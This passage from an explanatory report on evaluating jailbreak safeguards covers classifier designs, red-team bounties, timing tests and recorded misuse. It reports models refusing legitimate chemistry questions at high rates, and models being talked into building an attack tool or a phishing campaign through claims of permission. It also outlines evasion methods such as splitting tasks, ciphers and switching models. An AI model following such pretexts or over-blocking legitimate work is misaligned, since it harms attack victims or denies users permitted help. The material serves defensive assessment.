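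The average refusal rate also doesn't show that wrongful refusals affect some users much more than others. The classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam, but 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level one. They also blocked 3.4% of ordinary users' chemistry questions, in addition to the 3.6% that the model itself refused. A research chemist might therefore find the product useless even if a secretary never noticed the classifiers. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so the mistakes probably came partly from not understanding advanced chemistry well enough.

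Operators can also reduce the harm done by a false alarm. Fable 5 switches blocked requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user still gets an answer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that less than 5% of sessions involved a switch at launch and acknowledges that some of the blocked requests are harmless. The newsletter Interconnects, in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, called the filters quite sensitive and potentially frustrating. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's tests. If the update let through few additional attacks, most of the earlier switches were probably unnecessary.

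### Checking the whole conversation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing revealed in the separate classifiers. Attackers could scatter the parts of a request through harmless material so that the input classifier did not flag it. They could also have the model use agreed substitutes for sensitive words, so that the answer made sense only to someone who had read the prompt. Both attacks worked because neither classifier checked the whole exchange.

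These attacks often made the model much less capable, a loss known as the jailbreak tax. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond without a jailbreak, and 32.3% and 49% under two attacks of this kind. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers more than the losses reassured them, because it suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce capability less.

Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This removes much of the advantage of escalating gradually or explaining a code earlier in the conversation. The classifier doesn't help if the attacker spreads the work over several conversations or accounts, as in the split tasks that Kothamasu and colleagues tested. OpenAI says it has improved how GPT-6 Astra's safeguards handle context across conversations, which could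 help when all the conversations are on one account.

An exchange classifier has to process more text with a larger model, so Anthropic next looked for ways to make it cheaper. In a two-stage system, a small classifier checks everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The small classifier can afford many false alarms because they only trigger a second check. In the final version, a probe that reads the protected model's own internal activity does the first check. The model has already computed that activity while writing the answer, so the probe costs almost nothing. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores:

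final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The combination worked better than either part alone because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes. If two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 1%, but if they miss the same attacks, the second adds nothing. An operator who buys two similar filters may therefore gain little from the second.

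The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got at least half the reference detail on more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost relative to the first | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
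| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The very large reduction in computation is the clearest result. The security ranking is much less certain. If the final system had been as easy to break as the first, testers would still have had about a 15% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in so few attempts. For the exchange classifier, that chance is about 25%. The testers and some of the questions and payments also changed between rounds.

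Cunningham and colleagues contrast the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 study. But they measured the older design's refusal rate at only 0.073%, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two before it. The important advance is that one system now combines few refusals with long human testing. In about 1,736 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions with even half the reference detail. Testers needed at least 30 hours to find the one high-risk vulnerability.

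The bounty also produced no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts working outside it later found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. So when a bounty produces no universal jailbreak, this shows only that the participants didn't find one in the time they spent.

### Limits on accounts and tools

Limiting what an account can do can work even if the operator doesn't recognise the prompting method. An operator can restrict the number of attempts, watch accounts that trigger many warnings, and keep the riskiest abilities for customers whose identity it has checked. Anthropic does the last of these with the newest version of its strongest model. Everyone can use Fable 5.2, and organisations with a legitimate need can apply through verification programmes for the less restricted Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos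 5.2* (2026). OpenAI has trained Astra to behave differently towards users flagged as potentially high risk, according to its safety overview.

Account limits make it harder to search the range of possible attacks, though they don't narrow it. Testers of the final constitutional classifier found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. If an operator closed every account after 20 blocked prompts, a similar search would use up almost 10,000 accounts, assuming nearly all the attempts were blocked. The protection fails if attackers can create accounts cheaply, steal them, or practise on a similar model elsewhere.

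False alarms become more serious when they count against an account. At the 2025 study's 26% error rate on graduate chemistry questions, an honest chemist would reach 20 blocked prompts after about 77 questions. An operator who closes accounts automatically should therefore first measure false alarms among specialists, and give people a way to appeal.

Limits on an agent's tools work however an attack is worded, but they don't prevent harmful text or misuse of the tools it is allowed to use. They also tend to weaken over time, as people give the agent new permissions to make it more useful without repeating the security assessment.

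### Ten minutes or seven hours

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how long experts need to get past these defences. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had examined. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes on one leading system and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, on another released six months later.

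The first result means that an operator should plan for jailbreaks, even if the product's developer hasn't reported any. The second means that the effort spent on defences was still worthwhile. An attack that takes an expert seven hours is beyond many casual users, and each extra hour gives the operator more chances to notice the attempts.

The 40-fold increase partly reflects whether the developer had dealt with known methods, because the expert used an already public weakness against the older system but had to develop a new attack for the newer one. Once somebody publishes the seven-hour attack, other people may be able to repeat it in minutes until the developer stops it. The two attacks succeeded on 98% and 89% of requests. AISI adds that a model's compliance may not indicate the real risk, because the answers could be inaccurate or too difficult for a novice to use.

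The increase describes one pair of systems and one subject. AISI's other comparisons show how uneven protection is.

| What AISI compared | Less protected | Better protected |
|---|---|---|
| Subject, on the same model | Another kind of misuse: 10 minutes | Biological misuse: 5 hours |
| Access to the weights | Open: 20 minutes | Closed: 5 hours |

Biology is better protected partly because developers have aimed their extra classifiers at it. AISI also suggests that subjects with few harmless uses are easier to defend. A developer can block detailed questions about making a dangerous pathogen and inconvenience relatively few people. Cybersecurity is harder because a defender and a criminal looking for the same flaw may ask identical questions. A strong result on biology therefore doesn't show an operator that a model is well protected against requests for help with fraud or malicious code.

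Open models are hard to protect because whoever runs one can switch off the classifiers and easily remove the trained refusals. The developer can't fix a copy that someone has already downloaded. Greater capability doesn't protect a model by itself either. In data from a public competition to attack AI agents, differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes most of the difference between systems to the effort companies put into their defences.

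Later results fit this pattern. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that got past the best-defended systems, including deployed classifiers. AISI also tested the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to the technology news site The Decoder, AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

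FAR.AI measured cost instead of time when it attacked four models under identical conditions in July 2026. It broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each but did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The choice of supplier can evidently matter a great deal, at least for preventing help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, which FAR.AI tested.

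Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 shows both progress and the limits of testing before release. In Anthropic's own tests, an automated attacker had up to 400 turns per task and could backtrack whenever a safeguard blocked it. It succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% for Opus 4.8, the trade publication SC Media reported. Most of these tasks were simple, and Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreak on more realistic ones. About 100,000 attempts in a public bounty had produced two jailbreaks for particular tasks and no universal one. Yet within a month of launch, Anthropic had to add the classifier against the technique that led to export controls.

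For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity and accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless work. It reported no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, which does not rule out less serious ones. According to SecurityBrief UK, its draft severity scale has five levels, based partly on how much capability a jailbreak gives an attacker and how wide a range of tasks it works on. Such a scale helps an operator distinguish a trick that works on one trivial task from a universal jailbreak, when each would otherwise count as one failure.

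### Testing a defence fairly

A fair test includes whole families of attacks that the developers did not use for training or for setting thresholds. If a developer trains a classifier on one set of attacks and sets its threshold using another, neither set is a fair test. The assessor should keep a separate set that nobody on the development team has seen, and replace it once the developers have learned the results.

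A fixed set of attacks, however new, can't replace testers who adapt. The testers should know how the defence works, see what it blocks, and have enough time and money to change their approach. The bounty rules in the 2025 study are a good model because participants knew the design and got some feedback. Reports should give the number of testers, their hours and attempts, and the time taken to find each serious jailbreak, since finding no jailbreak in 2,000 hours is much stronger evidence that a defence works than finding none in 20.

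The test should also allow repeated attempts and report how many requests an attacker eventually gets the model to comply with, since the share of individual attempts blocked can be misleading. The attacker should be able to return to an earlier point in a conversation, as in Anthropic's 400-turn test, because real users can usually edit a message or start again.

Harmless requests need the same variety of forms as the attacks. Otherwise a filter could score very well by blocking anything unusual. Suppose a filter gave these invented results:

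| | Plain English | Ciphers, verse and rare languages |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests blocked | 99% | 97% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 0.1% | 60% |

The bottom row shows that the filter mostly reacts to a prompt's form, although the top row alone suggests that it recognises forbidden content in almost any form. Such a filter would treat many isiZulu speakers as attackers, and it might well miss a new method that looks ordinary. Refusal rates in real traffic would hardly show the problem. If one harmless prompt in 10,000 arrived in an unusual form, blocking 60% of such prompts would add only 0.006 percentage points to the overall rate.

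The assessor and the developer should agree beforehand on what counts as a success. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after it came out, and that Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak. Such disputes are hard to settle if nobody has defined how detailed an answer must be to count as a success, or whether publicly available information counts.

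Finally, the test must cover the product that customers will use, with its real settings and software. The error that let through 128 extra tokens was in the software around the classifier, so a test of the classifier alone would have missed it. After any change to the safeguards, the assessor should repeat at least the attacks that worked before and the harmless requests, because a repair that stops an attack may also block legitimate work.

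## Checking the estimate against recorded misuse

Once a model is in use, an assessor can compare the estimate from testing with what attackers have done. AI companies publish reports on accounts they have banned, and security researchers occasionally find attackers' own prompts. Most attackers in these records used a few simple methods, although researchers have catalogued hundreds. The other methods could still matter in practice, because attackers' choices depend on which defences they meet.

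### Prompt logs from attackers' machines

Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave logs of users' prompts on the computers where they run. In August 2026 Cisco's security research group, Talos, published an analysis of a large collection of these logs. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, hackers had exposed the logs online by mistake. The hackers had used AI to write malware, scale up criminal operations and look for security flaws.

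Talos found that most of the time, users said they had permission and the model complied. For example, they claimed to own the equipment or described the work as a security competition. Some split a task across several sessions or stored a claim of permission in files that the assistant reads each time it starts. Talos saw this across models and platforms, and found no sophisticated encoding.

Refusals often came too late. One model built a tool for flooding websites with traffic and objected only afterwards, when its user already seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions. Another model called a mass email campaign "phishing-adjacent", then withdrew the objection after its user made one unverified claim about where the addresses came from. An assessor who scored these conversations message by message would record several refusals, even though both users got what they wanted.

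Other refusals stayed in place. Some models would not test a company's systems without proof of authorisation, and one declined to attack a live website. Compliance didn't always lead to harm. In one case the assistant wrote and ran a password-guessing tool that tried about 1.9 million passwords without getting in. Talos also found that unskilled users got tools with limited functions and could hardly improve them.

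### How far to trust the logs

These logs can include misuse that company reports miss. A company can report only the misuse it notices, and it may not notice a user who gets past its filters with a cipher. Talos could read what people had typed whether or not a filter had flagged it.

But the logs come from people careless enough to expose them. Attackers who encode their prompts may also be more likely to secure their servers, so the collection probably contains too few sophisticated attackers. Talos gives no total for the logs or the people behind them, so readers can't convert "most of the time" into a success rate. The records also vary in completeness. For one operation that stole passwords and other credentials, the researchers recovered instruction files and tools but no conversations.

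Nearly all the logs concern coding and hacking, where many requests have legitimate uses. One set of files apparently belonged to a researcher following the rules of a bug bounty. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but that models also have to support people who look for vulnerabilities for a living. When such users say they have permission, the model is often right to accept the claim.

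The finding also seems to conflict with experiments in which claims of authorisation made refusals more common. Both results can hold if persistence explains much of the success in the logs, since people there could argue, rephrase or start a new session after a refusal. The logs are therefore weak evidence that a claim of permission usually works on the first try, and even weaker evidence about biological weapons and other heavily guarded subjects.

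### What AI companies report

Company reports cover more subjects and also describe mostly simple methods. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes state-linked hackers who asked Gemini to act as a security expert in an invented scenario. Google also reports that Gemini refused to find weaknesses in a compromised system until the user presented the task as a competition exercise. The user kept using this pretext for several weeks.

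Some misuse needs no jailbreak. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an app studio that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. Over two weeks, these personas talked with at least 25,000 users. The studio had told these users that the service was fully human. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception. A jailbreak test would not have detected this misuse, however many prompting methods it included.

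Attackers typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different models for different steps, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026). One company's records may therefore contain only part of an operation. The cases in the full report, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), are mainly scams and covert influence operations.

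The largest of these datasets, from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru, Moix and Klein matched the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques, and found 482 of them. That count measures the variety of what attackers wanted done, such as writing malware or stealing passwords, rather than how they worded their requests.

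An assessor can still use the results to choose test requests and decide which product to test. About 69% of the accounts sought help with developing attack tools. Only 6.5% used Claude to move between computers inside a victim's network, but that group had the highest average risk score. A test set with the same overall frequencies would therefore contain few of the most worrying requests. Four in five accounts used Claude Code, so testing only the chat website would miss the product that most of these attackers used.

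Both of Anthropic's datasets are selective, so neither can be used to estimate the share of all misuse that involves a particular method. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and Anthropic says it chose its case studies because they were notable and novel.

### Why the record understates the range

An attacker who gets an answer by claiming permission has no reason to learn a cipher. The recorded methods are therefore the ones that were easy to try and worked well enough against the defences of the time. Harder methods may work just as well but not appear in the records.

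Suppose 1,000 attackers each try three methods in order of effort and stop at the first success. Claiming to have permission works for 70% of those who try it, role-play for 50% and a cipher for 40%. The developer then improves the model so that claiming permission works for only 10%, while the other two rates stay the same.

| Method | Attackers who try it, before | Successes, before | Attackers who try it, after | Successes, after |
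|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of permission | 1,000 | 700 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Role-play | 300 | 150 | 900 | 450 |
| Cipher | 150 | 60 | 450 | 180 |
| All three | | 910 | | 730 |

These invented numbers illustrate two mistakes an assessor could make. Before the change, ciphers account for only 7% of successes, so they look unimportant. The developer then prevents 600 of the 700 successes with the most common method, but the total falls by only 20% because most of the attackers move on to the next method. The number who try ciphers triples even though the attackers are the same people. If a monitoring team sees more ciphers, the simple methods may have stopped working.

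Anthropic's report describes attackers who searched much more widely. AI labs that wanted to copy Claude's abilities tried to make it reveal its hidden reasoning, which they could use as training data. After Anthropic built defences against this, one lab sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the lab then ran a larger campaign using the techniques that had worked. The lab wanted training data rather than dangerous instructions, and it had far more resources than most criminals. Still, a determined attacker could be expected to do the same when the easy methods fail.

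Other attackers respond by splitting up the work. An Iranian group used Claude to develop surveillance malware, and Claude refused nine out of ten of the group's openly malicious requests. Anthropic says its safeguards were less consistent when the group divided the work into smaller sessions.

Attackers can also change models, and the cases in biology suggest this is often easier than finding a better prompt. Anthropic found a service that gave virologists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't operate. When Claude's safeguards interfered, the service's developers routed sensitive requests to a competitor's model. A bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two weaker models, because classifiers blocked such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic doesn't claim these scientists intended harm.

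It reports no misuse of its most heavily guarded models, Fable and Mythos, except in one case of copying. Their safeguards may have worked, attackers may have gone elsewhere, or some misuse may have gone undetected. An operator can't tell from this how many unusual prompting methods would succeed if attackers had no convenient alternative.

### Updating after release

Recorded misuse is most useful when assessors use it to change the next test. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company detects suspicious activity, investigates it, bans the accounts and uses what it learns to strengthen its safeguards. Google likewise used the case of the competition pretext to improve its classifiers and the model. An assessor can similarly add each newly recorded method, and variants of it, to the test set.

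Monitoring can find only attacks that leave some recognisable sign. A continuing bug bounty helps find others, because it gives outsiders a reason to report jailbreaks that no filter detected. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, whose method for estimating risk appears below, also suggest buying jailbreaks on black markets whenever a novice attacker could afford them. They would let testers search social media and other places where attackers share methods, too.

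The developer then has to turn a few reports into a defence. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng and colleagues proposed having a language model write many variants of each newly observed jailbreak and training a filter on them. The developer doesn't have to foresee every attack, but must notice each new one early and block it and its variants before many people use them. The filter should work best against attacks similar to those it was trained on, so one trained on variants of a role-play may do nothing against a new cipher.

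A jailbreak is useful only until it stops working, so how much an attacker gains from it depends on how fast they can use the answers. If an attacker can use three answers a day and the developer updates the filter every 24 hours, a new jailbreak yields about three usable answers. An agent that hacks into computers can use far more in that time. In one case that Talos studied, an assistant carried out more than 4,200 actions in two long sessions.

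### From attack effort to yearly risk

A developer has to decide whether all this leaves the risk low enough. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through this decision for an imaginary company in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. Their example concerns novices with less than $30,000 who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

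The company first pays testers to obtain answers to a representative set of harmful requests and records how long each answer takes them. It lets testers keep their accounts when they break the rules, because closing the accounts would interrupt the search for jailbreaks. It then adds the time an attacker would need to replace a closed account, which a separate team measures. The result is E(r), the total time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests.

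The yearly risk is then

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t. The integral is the average chance of success over all attempts. The company calculates R with the protected assistant and again without any assistant, and the difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

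Safeguards enter the calculation as lost time. If an attacker makes Q requests per day on an unprotected assistant, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, the same progress takes longer:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

Suppose an attacker would make one request a day without safeguards, and getting past the safeguards adds two days to each request. Each request then takes three days, so the attacker gets only as far in 90 days as they would have in 30 without safeguards. The table uses invented chances of success and assumes 20 attempts a year, with $500 million in damage per success.

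| Time invested | Share of attempts | No assistant | Unprotected assistant | Protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 70% | 0% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 90 days | 25% | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| 270 days | 5% | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| Average chance of success | | 0.225% | 2.2% | 0.59% |
| Expected damage per year | | $22.5 million | $220 million | $59 million |

The protected assistant adds $36.5 million a year to the expected damage, and the unprotected one would add $197.5 million.

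These figures assume that the safeguards hold all year. If somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, the protected assistant becomes an unprotected one for anybody who uses it. Suppose this happens on 1 October. If the developer can't stop the jailbreak before the end of the year, the added risk for the year is about

(9 × 36.5 + 3 × 197.5) / 12 = $76.8 million.

A repair within one month would reduce this to $49.9 million. If the jailbreak came out on 1 January and nobody stopped it, the figure would be the full $197.5 million.

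This average treats the danger as rising immediately, but attackers need time to use the answers. Clymer and colleagues therefore simulate individual attempts, some already under way when the jailbreak appears. In their example, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit, so the company has enough time if it always responds within one month, by strengthening the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access to the model. The three-month figure depends on the example's settings and would be different for another kind of harm.

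### Which inputs are guesses

The formula gives an exact-looking answer, but the developer can measure only some of what goes into it.

| Input | Source | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Time to get past the safeguards | Tests with paid attackers | Measured, then extrapolated |
| Chance of success with an unprotected assistant | Capability tests and expert judgement | Partly measured |
| Chance of success without an assistant | Expert judgement | Guess |
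| Attempts per year | Expert judgement | Guess |
| Time attackers will invest | Expert judgement | Guess |
| Damage per success | Expert judgement | Guess |
| Date of a universal jailbreak | Chosen for the simulation | Assumption |
| Time to repair the safeguards | Company policy, which drills can test | Partly measurable |

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and recommend choosing cautious values. The uncertainties multiply, so if the number of attempts and the damage per success could each be ten times higher or lower, the $36.5 million in the example could be anything from $365,000 to $3.65 billion. Comparisons are more reliable because both inputs cancel out. The unprotected assistant in the example adds 5.4 times as much risk as the protected one, whatever the values of those inputs. A developer can therefore be more confident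 using the calculation to choose between two sets of safeguards than to show that either is safe enough.

Even the measured input depends on the range of prompting methods, because testers who overlook a family of attacks will overestimate the time an attacker needs. The attacker must also have to spend that time repeatedly for safeguards to help much. An expert may need seven hours to find a universal jailbreak, but if it then works for every request, that hardly slows down a 30-day project. In the example, safeguards help so much only because each request takes the attacker two more days, which in practice would require quick fixes for jailbreaks or effective account bans.

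Recorded misuse gives some reason to doubt that bans keep attackers out for long. Anthropic closed the virology service's accounts, but the operator was back within days and soon using subscriptions under new identities. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes attackers who register accounts automatically and replace them as needed. The imaginary company checks its customers' identities, which should make it harder to open new accounts after a ban, but a real developer should measure how long a banned attacker stays out before adding that time to the estimate.

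The simulation also assumes that a public jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers. If the number of attempts doubled while the jailbreak worked, one month of exposure in the example would raise the year's added risk to about $68 million instead of $49.9 million. A developer can partly check this assumption by counting suspicious accounts before and after a jailbreak becomes public, though the count will miss accounts that no filter flags.

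Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is hard to justify when an attacker can do great harm quickly or with few requests. In one break-in that Anthropic investigated, the attackers went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A promise to repair the safeguards within a month, or even a day, would not have protected that company.
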